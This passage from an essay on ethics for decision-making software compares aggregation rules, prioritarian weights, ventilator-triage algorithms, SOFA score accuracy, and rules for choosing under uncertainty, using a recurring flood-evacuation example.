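Scanlon accepts that numbers can break ties between equally serious harms, but he rejects adding up small ones. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television station's transmitter room, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

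A utilitarian has to say that Jones should wait if there are enough viewers. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) admit in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* that such sums can look wrong. They compare 100 mild pains, each lasting ten minutes and caused by one unit of some stimulus, with ten minutes of agony caused by 75 units. A standard calculation counts the mild pains as worse, but most people would choose them over the agony, even if they had to bear all 100 in one life.

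Societies accept trades of this kind all the time, which is a problem for Scanlon's position. Savulescu notes that 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year and that speed is a major contributor. Countries still allow fast driving, partly because it saves time. A defender of Scanlon can reply that each driver accepts a small risk in exchange for a benefit to themselves, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match. But comparing complaints one by one also gives strange results for larger harms, such as requiring rescuers to save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis.

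*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a view between these two, called limited aggregation. On this view, a large number of people facing permanent confinement to bed can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of very minor harms can. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2017) gives a test for which claims to add. A claim counts if an outsider could sympathise with the claimant's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. An outsider could sympathise with someone who would rather avoid paralysis than save a stranger's life, but hardly with someone who would let Jones suffer in order to see a goal.

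A program would need a number in place of sympathy. It could count person *i*'s loss only if

loss*ᵢ* ≥ *r* × (largest competing loss)

with *r* set at, say, 0.2. All 90 people in the flood case face the same loss if the program counts lives, so everyone's claim counts and L wins as before. If it counts life-years, a care-home resident stands to lose 5 years and a district resident 50. The residents' claims then fall below the cut-off, and the program would rescue one person from the district rather than all 50 from the care home. An ordinary sum of life-years would at least give the residents some weight.

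Another difficulty arises with three or more groups. Suppose the designer accepts these judgements:

- One death outweighs any number of broken arms.
- A thousand cases of paralysis outweigh one death.
- A million broken arms outweigh a thousand cases of paralysis.

Each of these judgements seems defensible, but together they form a cycle. If a program compares two options, keeps the winner and compares it with the third, the third option always wins, so the order of the list determines whom the crews rescue. Van Gils, who proposes a more precise version of the view, counts cases with several groups among the main objections to it. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* argues that Voorhoeve's defence depends on one interpretation of how to compare claims without adding them and overlooks the alternatives.

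Limited aggregation can still work as a policy if a government fixes the cut-off in advance. Voorhoeve discusses a Dutch proposal for health funding that gives more severe conditions extra weight and lets moderate and large burdens compete for money. The proposal caps a treatment's cost per healthy year saved at €80,000 times the burden of the illness, which is scored from 0 (no health problems) to 1 (death). The cap is €20,000 for an illness with a burden of 0.25 and €60,000 for one with a burden of 0.75.

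### The rival rules as formulas

In the flood case as first described, L gives all 90 people a 60 per cent chance. H gives the care-home residents certainty and the district residents nothing, and S does the reverse. L also has the fewest expected deaths, so it is the best option on both fairness and numbers. If the levee's chance of holding falls below 5/9, or about 0.56, L is still the fairest option but leads to more expected deaths than H.

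Let *p*ᵢ be person *i*'s chance of survival under an option. The table gives the option that each rule selects and the expected deaths.

| Rule | Formula | Levee at 0.6 | Levee at 0.35 | Levee at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | maximise Σᵢ *p*ᵢ | L, 36 | H, 40 | H, 40 |
| Extra weight for the worse off | maximise Σᵢ √*p*ᵢ | L, 36 | L, 58.5 | H, 40 |
| Worst-off person first | maximise the lowest *p*ᵢ | L, 36 | L, 58.5 | L, 85.5 |
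| Lottery weighted by group size | H with probability 5/9, S with 4/9 | H or S, 44.4 | H or S, 44.4 | H or S, 44.4 |
| Coin toss | H or S with probability 1/2 each | H or S, 45 | H or S, 45 | H or S, 45 |

Only the first rule always minimises expected deaths. Under the square-root rule, raising someone's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent counts for more than raising another person's from 80 to 90. With the levee at 0.35, L therefore scores 53.2 and H scores 50, so the program would choose L, which gives everyone some chance of survival but results in 18.5 more expected deaths.

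A rule that puts the worst-off person first goes much further. It recommends L even if the levee is almost certain to fail, because H and S each leave somebody with no chance. If the designer adds a coin toss between H and S, everyone has a 50 per cent chance, and the rule recommends the toss whenever the levee's chance of holding is below 0.5. When that chance is 0.05, switching from L to the toss cuts expected deaths from 85.5 to 45. The toss helps only if the designer applies the rule to people's chances before the toss rather than to how the worst-off person ends up, because somebody dies whichever way the coin lands.

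Nobody should prefer either lottery to L while the levee's chance of holding is 0.6. The weighted lottery gives a care-home resident a 56 per cent chance of survival and a district resident 44 per cent, so all 90 people would be better off with L. If L weren't available, choosing the weighted lottery over H would add 4.4 expected deaths but give the district residents some chance of survival.

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off, and that weight more often applies to how well people end up than to their chances. Suppose a relief program can raise one household's wellbeing from 1 to 4 or another's from 16 to 24. The second gain is larger, but if the program counts the square root of wellbeing, the first household gains 1 and the second gains 0.9, so the program helps the worse-off household. This avoids the main fault of always putting the worst-off person first, a rule that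 would direct everything to that household for even the slightest improvement. Savulescu calls the pursuit of pure equality absurd for a similar reason.

The designer still has to choose how steeply the weight falls, and the theory doesn't supply a number. The designer also has to decide who is worse off. The care-home residents have the least time left to live, but they have already had long lives, so extra weight could go to either group.

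A further objection arises even when only one person is affected. Suppose she can have a wellbeing of 5 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 10. The gamble averages 5.5, but under the square root it scores 2.08 and the certain 5 scores 2.24, so the program refuses the gamble. If average wellbeing is the right measure of what is good for her, the program has chosen the worse option for her. Applying the square root to each person's average wellbeing across the possible outcomes avoids this conflict with Ex-Ante Pareto, but it violates expected utility theory when it favours a coin toss. So a prioritarian designer has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises, unless the square root already describes how good gambles are for people.

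Utilitarians also have a reason to help the worse off. Card and Smith appeal to diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of the same resource to do more good for someone who has less. After a flood, a hundred pounds may replace a poor family's only heater but barely matter to a rich family. This is a reason to give the money to the poor family even if their welfare counts no more than anyone else's. The argument no longer applies if someone else would benefit more from the money, perhaps because the poorest person is too ill to make use of it.

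### An algorithm for allocating ventilators

Hospitals that feared running out of ventilators in 2020 couldn't wait for philosophers to settle these disputes. Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020), in *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, proposed a procedure that applies different principles in a fixed order:

1. Ask the patient. Doctors must respect a competent refusal, but they may be unable to grant a request.
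2. Check urgency. If the need isn't urgent, try a lower level of care first.
3. Check supply. If there are enough ventilators, treat equal need equally, usually in order of arrival. If there aren't, try to get more.
4. If supply is still short, save the most lives. Doctors estimate each patient's chance of survival and length of treatment, and generally treat those with a high score and withhold the ventilator from those with a low one.
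5. If there are too many patients with similar scores, use one or more optional rules that each society selects for itself.

The fourth step uses a "resource-adjusted probability ratio":

ratio = chance of survival ÷ (expected length of treatment ÷ average length of treatment)

A patient who has a 50 per cent chance of survival and needs ten days of treatment, when the average is five, scores 25 per cent. Needing twice the average time halves the score because two patients who need five days each can use the same ventilator in turn. As an illustration, Savulescu and colleagues suggest high priority for patients with over an 80 per cent chance of survival and low priority for those with under 10 per cent, with both limits changing as supply changes. All six sets of guidelines they compared considered the chance of survival, but none considered the length of treatment.

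The ratio has two weaknesses. Freeing a ventilator early saves somebody only if another patient will need it, so the division makes sense while a queue is forming but not for the last patients of a wave. The formula also leaves out the chance of survival without treatment. Someone whose chance would rise from 60 to 90 per cent scores higher than someone whose chance would rise from 0 to 70, though the ventilator does more for the second person. The urgency check may catch some of these cases. Savulescu's 2025 account refers instead to the increase in the chance of survival, which is the better measure.

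The optional rules in the fifth step draw on different theories. Egalitarians would favour a lottery, while utilitarians would favour a second triage by expected length and quality of life, perhaps with a minimum of five further years. A society can also prioritise health workers or younger people, or offer patients with uncertain prospects a limited period of treatment that ends if they don't improve.

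Tie-breaking rules can conflict. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu and colleagues invent Alessandro, a 68-year-old doctor who caught Covid-19 from his patients, and Jason, a 52-year-old businessman who caught it while travelling. If their scores were equal, priority for health workers would give Alessandro the last ventilator, and priority for the young would give it to Jason. The algorithm leaves the choice to the society using it. The society's choice may be illegal. Germany's constitutional court, for example, excluded life expectancy beyond the acute illness as a criterion.

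### How the algorithm combines theories and public attitudes

Savulescu defends the order of the steps with a method he calls collective reflective equilibrium. The method adapts John Rawls's proposal that people compare their judgements about cases with general principles and revise either until they fit. Savulescu adds the public's judgements, which researchers can collect through surveys, citizen juries or online experiments. Saving the greatest number became a compulsory step because it had strong public support and because he found that it was justified under both utilitarianism and contractualism. Contractualism here means asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people at sea would have a 5/6 chance of living if the coastguard saved the larger group.

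This agreement between theories is less impressive than it sounds. Another of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism starts from an observer with an equal chance of being anyone, so a utilitarian answer isn't surprising. Rawls refused to let people behind the veil of ignorance rely on such probabilities, and his principle for social institutions favours the worst-off group. Savulescu does call his version simplified and accepts that a fuller exercise would include more theories.

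The surveys also contain preferences that a hospital should hesitate to adopt. Respondents favoured patients who were more likely to survive, would live longer, were younger or needed cheaper treatment, but they also favoured non-disabled people over disabled people. Savulescu thinks that blind, deaf and paralysed people have a strong claim to equal consideration, so he can't simply follow the majority. Yet he says it isn't clear how to choose between the theory and the public's judgement when they conflict, and that he and his colleagues didn't try to reconcile the two when they built the algorithm.

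John Harris, who objected to quality-adjusted life-years, considers it outrageous to let mere preferences determine who lives. Savulescu agrees that moral choices need reasons, but he replies that philosophers disagree about which theory is right and that a democracy needs policies it can put into practice. His reply justifies consulting the public, but it doesn't settle what a hospital should do when the public prefers something unjust.

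Because the procedure is a compromise, no single theory supports all of it. A pure utilitarian would maximise quality-adjusted life-years from the start, and Savulescu concedes that the algorithm is only partly utilitarian. Someone who shares Taurek's view would object that patients with poor prospects never reach the lottery. The fixed order also means that a small difference at an early step can outweigh a large difference at a later one. With a cut-off at 80 per cent and equal lengths of treatment, a patient with an 81 per cent chance and one year to live goes ahead of another with a 79 per cent chance and forty years to live.

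Because the order is written down, critics can at least see which value they would move or remove. Savulescu suggests that developers could program such procedures into AI, but the 2020 paper leaves the final decision with clinicians.

### When an equal result is a bad one

Computer scientists usually test a program's fairness by comparing groups. One common definition, statistical parity, requires it to give favourable decisions to the same proportion of each group. Other definitions compare error rates, and under most conditions a program can't satisfy all the definitions at once. Card and Smith object, from a consequentialist standpoint, that these tests cover only the people about whom the program decides, measure only the immediate result, and rest on the assumption that only a particular statistical pattern matters morally. For example, a bank that lends to the same proportion of young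 and old applicants satisfies statistical parity between them, whether its loans ruin borrowers or help them start businesses.

Statistical parity for ventilators would compare the proportions of disabled and non-disabled patients who received one. It wouldn't measure how many of them lived, or show whether disabled people had stopped coming to hospital because they expected to be turned away. But an auditor can check proportions from hospital records, and nobody can check that a program has considered every consequence. Card and Smith accept that consequentialism offers no easy way to make software fair, and they regard any choice of what to value as political.

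Researchers working on equity in RODOS, the nuclear-emergency system, found in the 1990s that rules which appear to treat population groups equitably can have unreasonable effects. In the flood case, suppose the levee has already failed, so that only H and S remain, and the town adopts a rule that the death rates in the care home and the district should be as close as possible. Under H, nobody dies in the care home and everybody dies in the district. If the crews do nothing, everybody dies in both places. The rule ranks doing nothing first because the rates are equal, and 50 people die whom the crews could have saved. A designer could prevent this by first removing any option that is worse than another for some people and better for nobody. Doing nothing would fail that check, because evacuating the care home saves 50 people and leaves the other 40 no worse off.

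## Predicting results and choosing when probabilities are doubtful

The ventilator algorithm ranks patients mainly by their chance of survival, so an error in estimating that chance changes who gets treated. Most US plans for a severe shortage took the estimate from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for signs of failure in each of six areas: lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood and brain. A higher total, up to 24, means a sicker patient.

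### Survival scores in Covid-19 triage plans

These plans, known as crisis standards of care, sort patients into tiers by score. In the worst shortages, only the top tier gets intensive care. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined three widely imitated systems. The top tier covers scores of 0 to 5 in Pennsylvania's system, 0 to 7 in New York's and 0 to 8 in Maryland's, so a patient with 6 points would get intensive care under New York's and Maryland's systems but not Pennsylvania's.

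In spring 2021, Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that no hospital had yet needed to use such a plan. Researchers therefore tested the score on records of patients who had received ordinary care.

One test is how well the score ranks patients by their risk of death. Statisticians measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A result of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals in *Equitably allocating resources during crises* (2021). SOFA's result was 0.68, compared with 0.76 for a rival score that relies on laboratory results.

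SOFA did much worse among patients who already needed life support. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 such patients at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest, where 90 per cent of the admissions in the sample were Covid-positive. They fitted their models at 12 of the hospitals and tested them at the other ten, where SOFA scored 0.54 and New York's tiers 0.51. A hospital that used those tiers would have saved hardly more lives than one that chose patients at random.

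Another test is calibration. If a well-calibrated score gives each of 100 patients a 20 per cent risk of death, about 20 of them will die. In the same ten hospitals, a model that used SOFA alone predicted that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, and 5 per cent did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14 per cent, and 31 per cent died.

Calibration also differs by race. Miller and colleagues used the records of 95,549 Black and white patients from 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The two groups had the same median score, and almost the same proportion of their stays reached Pennsylvania's top tier, 66.9 per cent for Black patients and 68.0 per cent for white patients. But within that tier, 2.7 per cent of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients', a difference that comparing only the proportions in the tier would not reveal. So some Black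 patients just below the tier had as good a chance of survival as white patients inside it.

To equalise the risk, Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-off for Black patients by two points. By that measure, the Pennsylvania system would have wrongly put Black patients in a lower tier in 15.6 per cent of their stays during a severe shortage. In a mild shortage, it would have done so in only 2.3 per cent of their stays, but those stays made up more than half of the Black patients' stays that it would have excluded. Ashana and colleagues estimated in a simulation that SOFA would wrongly keep 9.4 per cent of Black patients out of the top tier.

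There is less evidence from Covid-19 patients. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, a study of one large health system, found higher SOFA scores among Black patients but no significant difference in deaths. This is consistent with the earlier pattern but does not prove it. In the hospitals where Hermsen and colleagues tested their models, SOFA predicted a death rate of 13.6 per cent for Black patients, and the actual rate was 12.0 per cent. The gap was wider for Hispanic patients, with a predicted rate of 13.2 per cent and an actual rate of 8.9 per cent.

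Part of the cause may be creatinine, the blood marker that SOFA uses to assess kidney function. Its average level is higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Ashana and colleagues found that removing creatinine from the score reduced the racial error, but this also removes information about patients whose kidneys are failing. Separate cut-offs for Black and white patients would correct the error directly, but triage would then depend explicitly on race.

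Adding age helps too, partly because Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. It raised the score for ranking patients correctly from 0.54 to 0.62. In the model of Hermsen and colleagues, ten years of age add as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points, so a 70-year-old with 5 points ranks slightly behind a 50-year-old with 10. Many states had removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. They have to choose between leaving age out and using a rule that would probably save more people.

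### When a forecast acts as a weight

The objective function multiplies probabilities by weights, so an error in one has the same effect as an error in the other. Suppose two patients would each have a 70 per cent chance of survival with treatment, and the designer gives both a weight of 1. If the program forecasts 60 per cent for one of them, it treats that patient as though the forecast were right and the weight were 0.86. A third patient with a 65 per cent chance then goes ahead of the underestimated patient but behind the other. An auditor who reads the code will see equal weights and may conclude that the program is impartial.

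Following a forecast can also make it come true. Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 20 per cent chance of survival with treatment, doctors withhold ventilators from all of them, and all 100 die. Anyone who checks the forecast against the records will conclude that it was too optimistic and may lower it further, because the records don't show that treatment would have saved 20 of the patients.

Milder versions of this problem occur in ordinary hospitals. Hermsen and colleagues counted a transfer to hospice as a death. Doctors make such transfers because they expect the patient to die, so the model learns to predict an outcome that partly reflects doctors' expectations. Miller and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their analysis with only the patients who had received full treatment, and the racial difference remained.

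Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If a warning of 90 deaths empties the town and nobody dies, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. The remedy in both cases is to store each forecast with the action that followed, and to compare it only with cases in which people took the same action. A triage score therefore needs testing on data from before the rule takes effect, because afterwards nobody will know how the rejected patients would have fared.

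### Why many consequentialists use expected value

A perfectly calibrated forecast would still leave the mayor uncertain, because a levee with a 60 per cent chance of holding may fail. Consequentialists most often handle this uncertainty by choosing the option with the highest expected value. If 1,000 towns each faced the flood case and their levees failed independently, choosing L everywhere would lead to about 36,000 deaths and choosing H everywhere to 40,000. L would almost certainly be better overall, even though it would be worse in about 400 of the towns.

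This argument is weaker for a mayor who will face one great flood in her career, but a national authority that writes the rule for every town can rely on it. Averaging over many towns evens out bad luck but doesn't correct a mistake that forecasters have made everywhere. If the true chance is 0.5 because of such a mistake, L leads to about 45,000 deaths.

People may also reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2023) discusses the view that two rational people can value every outcome alike and still choose differently because one is more averse to risk. The 90 people in danger may disagree in this way, but the program has to apply one attitude to all of them.

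Designers who adopt expected value often compute it wrongly by feeding a single best guess into each stage of the model. Leonelli and Smith's *Using Graphical Models and Multi-attribute Utility Theory for Probabilistic Uncertainty Handling* illustrates this with an invented nuclear accident, in which the harm is the number of people with symptoms multiplied by the cost. Since the cost rises with the number of people affected, the harm grows roughly with the square of that number. If two people are certain to be affected, the square is 4. If there is an even chance that none or four are affected, the average number of people is still two, but the average square is 8.

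When Leonelli and Smith compared responses to a radiation release using best guesses alone, evacuation scored 13 and protective measures such as shelter scored 17.5, where a lower score is better. When they included the uncertainty, evacuation scored 29 and protective measures 23.5, so the advice changed from evacuation to protective measures. The team predicting the release should therefore pass on its whole range of estimates to the team predicting illness.

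### Three rules and a doubtful levee

All of this assumes that someone can supply the probabilities. When a risk is known, informed people accept one probability for it, perhaps because engineers have tested hundreds of similar levees. When the probability is disputed, several estimates are defensible. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend a single set of probabilities, or even a single model of how a levee might fail.

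If *q* is the chance that the reinforced levee holds, L leads to 90 × (1 − *q*) expected deaths. This is below H's 40 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If the engineers' estimates of *q* run from 0.4 to 0.8, L's expected deaths run from 54 to 18, and the mayor can't tell whether L is better than H.

Two well-known rules do not require settling on one probability. The first is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The second is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the number of extra deaths compared with the option that would have been best given how things turned out. A designer can apply either rule to the final outcomes or to the expected deaths across the range of *q*.

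| Rule | H | S | L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths at *q* = 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 36 | L |
| Deaths in the worst outcome | 40 | 50 | 90 | H |
| Largest regret over outcomes | 40 | 50 | 50 | H |
| Highest expected deaths, *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 | 40 | 50 | 54 | H |
| Largest regret in expected deaths, *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 | 22 | 32 | 14 | L |

The worst-case rule suits someone who distrusts every available probability. It also stops an official from getting a favourite plan approved by exaggerating its chance of success. But it can be absurdly cautious. If the levee were 99 per cent certain to hold, L would have 0.9 expected deaths, yet the rule applied to outcomes would still require H, under which 40 people would die.

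The result also depends on which disasters somebody has thought of. If an engineer points out that the flood could sweep away the evacuation buses with all 50 residents and 10 crew on board, H's worst case becomes 100 deaths and H ranks below L. A plan that nobody has examined closely will tend to do well under this rule.

Minimising the largest regret takes account of missed opportunities, which the worst-case rule ignores. When applied to outcomes, this rule counts H's failure to save the 40 people in the district if the levee would have held. It still chooses H at any value of *q*, because it doesn't use the odds. When applied to expected deaths across the range, it chooses L, which is equivalent to acting on the midpoint of 0.6. Two programs could therefore both minimise the largest regret but send the crews to different places.

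Another weakness of regret is that an option's score depends on which other options are on the list. The program in the first section scored every option before removing the forbidden ones, which does no harm with expected value because each option's score is independent of the others. But D, with 10 deaths at any *q*, changes the regret of the other options. If D is on the list during scoring, L's largest regret across the range rises to 44 and H's to 30, so the program recommends H once it has removed D. If it removes D first, it recommends L. A program that uses regret therefore has to remove forbidden options before it scores the rest.

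Expected value goes wrong differently, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can decide the result. Suppose someone suggests that reinforcing the levee has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the flood into a city downstream and killing five million people. That raises L's expected deaths from 36 to 41, so H, at 40, becomes the better option. Nobody could check such a probability to within a factor of ten. The worst-case rule is even more vulnerable to such suggestions, since it would count all five million deaths however small the chance.

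Requiring evidence for every rare catastrophe, and looking for equally rare ones under the other options, is a better safeguard than ignoring any probability below a cut-off. An analyst can divide one danger into a thousand scenarios that each fall below the cut-off, and the software would then ignore the whole danger. The other options need checking because they can carry rare risks too. For example, leaving the crews idle near a weak levee might also endanger the city.

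None of the rules is right for every case. Other rules rarely do better than expected value when good records support the probabilities and similar decisions recur, as in ambulance dispatch. A worst-case rule makes more sense when an action is irreversible and the safer alternative sacrifices little. The flood case doesn't fit that description, because choosing H for safety means accepting 40 certain deaths.

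### Fairness of prospects or of final results

Using expected deaths to compare policies means judging each person's situation by their risk before the event. An egalitarian has to decide whether to compare those risks or how people end up. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, discuss policies that are slightly worse for each person in expectation but much better for whoever ends up worst off. Their example is a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force about mammograms. Screening can save a woman whose cancer would otherwise kill her, but it exposes many others to false alarms and needless treatment.

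In an example with invented numbers, each of 1,000 people loses 1 unit of wellbeing under plan A. Under plan B, one of them, whom nobody can yet identify, loses 900 units, and the others lose nothing. Each person's expected loss is 1 unit under A and 0.9 under B, so everyone has reason to prefer B. Under Harsanyi's third premise, Ex-Ante Pareto, B is therefore the better plan.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the mayor should choose as she would with full information. If an egalitarian mayor learned that the victim under B would be Ann, she would choose A, because a loss of 1 each is small compared with Ann's loss of 900. She would make the same choice if the victim were anyone else in the town. Since she already knows that she would choose A with full information, she should choose it now.

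A defender of B can reply that A gives every resident a worse prospect, and that nobody can justify A to any of them by appealing to their own interests. This is a serious objection, but it partly depends on how one describes people. B offers a better prospect to a resident described as "Ann" but not to one described as "the person who will lose 900 units". *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle isn't fully defined until someone settles such questions.

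The full-information argument also applies to the medical robot that gives three patients a drug before anyone knows which of them the drug will kill. If a designer would refuse to kill the healthy patient once the form of the disease was known, then by this argument the designer must also refuse to give the drug in advance. Two patients would then die instead of one. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to give people's prospects some weight.

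In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose that fairness depends on both a person's final wellbeing and their expected wellbeing. A program could implement this as a weighted average of the two, but someone would have to choose another weight. The dispute doesn't affect the choice between L and H, because L gives all 90 people equal chances and equal results. It matters more for screening programmes, evacuation drills and other measures that impose a small burden on many people to protect a few.

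### Effects that nobody can foresee

The flood calculations count only the people in danger tonight, but an action's effects continue for centuries. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves consequentialists without guidance. Many actions affect which people will be born, if only by changing when their parents meet. Those people then affect others, so we can foresee only a tiny fraction of an action's consequences. If rightness depends on all of them, we almost never know which acts are right. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, an extreme implication is that a consequentialist couldn't say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

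Consequentialists sometimes answer that remote effects fade away, or that the good and bad ones cancel out. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejects both answers. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This can change which child they conceive, and everything that child does is then an effect of the help. Such effects do not cancel out either. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 effects of equal size usually add up to far more than any one of them.

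Greaves's own answer relies on expected value. For every story in which rescuing the care home leads to some distant disaster and reinforcing the levee prevents it, there is an opposite story that is equally likely on the evidence. The two cancel out, so the difference in expected value depends only on effects that people have some reason to predict.

Lenman had already objected that this relies on a faulty principle, that two possibilities should be given equal probability when no evidence favours either. The principle can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give red a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves thinks the principle is safe for the two opposite stories, which have the same form. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) adds that nobody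 can reason practically without it, including about their own interests.

A harder problem arises when there are specific reasons to expect indirect effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks the expected-value answer doesn't apply to it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that her distinction between simple and complex cases holds up, which would leave consequentialists in a worse position than she believes.

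For the next few hours in the town, most of the unforeseeable effects are of the simple kind. For example, nobody has any reason to think that H rather than L will delay a future tyrant's parents. But there is a systematic difference, because people in the district have 50 years left to live and some will have children, while care-home residents will not. Whether a larger population is better or worse for everyone else is disputed, with evidence on both sides. A consequentialist who counted every effect would have to answer that question before comparing S with H.

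The mayor can reasonably leave those effects out, but she should recognise that doing so is a decision about whom the program counts. Complex cluelessness matters more in practice when a government writes standing rules. If the threshold for evacuation is low, people may learn to leave promptly, or they may learn to ignore alarms. A stronger levee protects a town, but people may also build more behind it. These effects are partly measurable, so researchers can reduce the doubt by studying earlier floods.

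### Methods for updating and testing a forecast

When the doubt is about facts, new evidence can reduce it. Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising a probability. It multiplies the prior probability of each model by the probability of the new observation under that model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the mayor starts with two equally credible models of the levee. In one it is strong and holds with probability 0.8, and in the other it is weak and holds with probability 0.4. The average probability of holding is 0.6, so L is the better choice. A crew then reports water seeping through the base, which happens at 30 per cent of strong levees and 60 per cent of weak ones. The strong model's credibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the levee's chance of holding falls to 0.53. L's expected deaths rise to 42, so the program should now recommend H.

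The initial credibilities still affect the choice. If the mayor had first given the strong model a credibility of 2/3, the same report would have left it at 0.6, and L would still have been the better option. Updating also can't add a missing model to the list. If the real danger is a drifting barge that neither model includes, more seepage readings won't reveal it.

Before measurements arrive, the nuclear-emergency system RODOS runs its dispersion model many times, varying the amount of released material and the wind direction. The wind directions vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. As monitoring stations report, RODOS updates its forecasts by combining their readings with the simulations. Hiete and colleagues explain that officials then see a map of the probability that the dose in each place will exceed the level for sheltering. The map uses only six colours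 so that people can read it quickly, and it remains readable when printed in black and white. Hiete and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model itself are harder to represent.

Waiting for evidence can be worthwhile. If the mayor could learn which levee model was right before sending the crews, she would choose H in one case and L in the other, and expected deaths would average 29 instead of 36. An inspection is therefore worthwhile if the delay causes fewer than 7 additional expected deaths. Some designers give flexible plans extra points for this reason, but Hiete and colleagues warn that flexibility isn't valuable in itself. Leaving other sequences of actions open adds nothing if one sequence is best whatever happens.

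Under deep uncertainty, analysts often look for an option that does tolerably well under many models instead of best under one. The mayor might set a limit of 45 expected deaths. H meets it everywhere, and L meets it when *q* is at least 0.5, which is three-quarters of the range from 0.4 to 0.8. With a limit of 30, H never meets it and L does so in a third of the range. This method doesn't require anyone to choose a probability, but the ranking depends on the limit, and counting models gives an advantage to any view represented by several similar models.

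### Judging a decision from its possible endings

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different procedure, hypothetical retrospection. A person imagines each way an action could end and asks whether, looking back, the decision was defensible given what they knew when they made it. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into an algorithm:

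1. List the possible endings of each action, with their probabilities.
2. For each ending, assume that the action was acceptable.
3. Reject that assumption if another action could have ended better by some moral principle and also had better prospects by that principle beforehand.
4. Add up the probabilities of each action's endings that survive, and choose the action with the highest total.

In the flood case with *q* at 0.6, suppose the mayor chooses L and the levee fails. H would have saved 50 people, but her decision stands because L had fewer expected deaths. If she chooses H, her decision does not stand, because L might have saved everyone and had fewer expected deaths. The total is 1 for L and 0 for H. The regret rule, by contrast, counts the 50 extra deaths against L even though nobody could have known that the levee would fail.

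When lives are the only value, the procedure always gives the same answer as expected value, because no ending of the option with the highest expected value can fail the third step. In such cases it provides an explanation that the mayor could give afterwards. It can reach a different answer once a designer adds rules or ranks some values above others. Kolker and colleagues tested it on a library program that could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing a test from 30 to 54 per cent, and the algorithm selected it. When they added a rule against misusing data, the algorithm withheld it.

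They also let designers place some values in a higher class that lower ones can never outweigh. Kolker and colleagues admit that the higher class takes priority however unlikely the outcome, which brings back the problem of tiny chances. A program that put deaths in the highest class would let every home in a town be destroyed to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of one death.

The algorithm accepts probabilities in words as well as numbers, using a scale that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent devised. "Probable" means 75 per cent, give or take 12. If the engineers call it probable that the levee will hold, the whole range, 63 to 87 per cent, lies above 5/9, and the mayor can choose L without a more exact figure. "Chances about even" covers 40 to 60 per cent, which includes 5/9, so the mayor would need a more exact figure to choose.

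Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the method to sequences of actions. In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each of the next two hours, or 84 per cent overall. If he takes the insulin, the expected number of deaths between the two of them is 0.5. A program that looked only one hour ahead would understate the risk of waiting as 60 per cent. The extended method still evaluates only how each sequence ends, so it can miss harm along the way that someone later repairs.

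### Reporting that a ranking is not settled

A ranked list leaves out most of these doubts. With L at 36 and H at 40, the mayor can't tell whether the next gauge reading could reverse the order. A more useful report would show that L leads to fewer expected deaths than H only if the levee's chance of holding is above 56 per cent, and that the engineers' estimates run from 40 to 80 per cent. It could also note that an inspection of the levee might settle the question, and how long she can safely wait for it.

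RODOS has some of these features. Its bar charts show each option's score near the bottom and top of its likely range. It can also vary several inputs at once, which reveals reversals in the ranking of options that an analyst would miss by changing one input at a time. Hiete and colleagues suggest that group discussions can go faster if the program accepts a range of weights instead of a single number, because members needn't argue over a weight when the ranking stays the same across the range.

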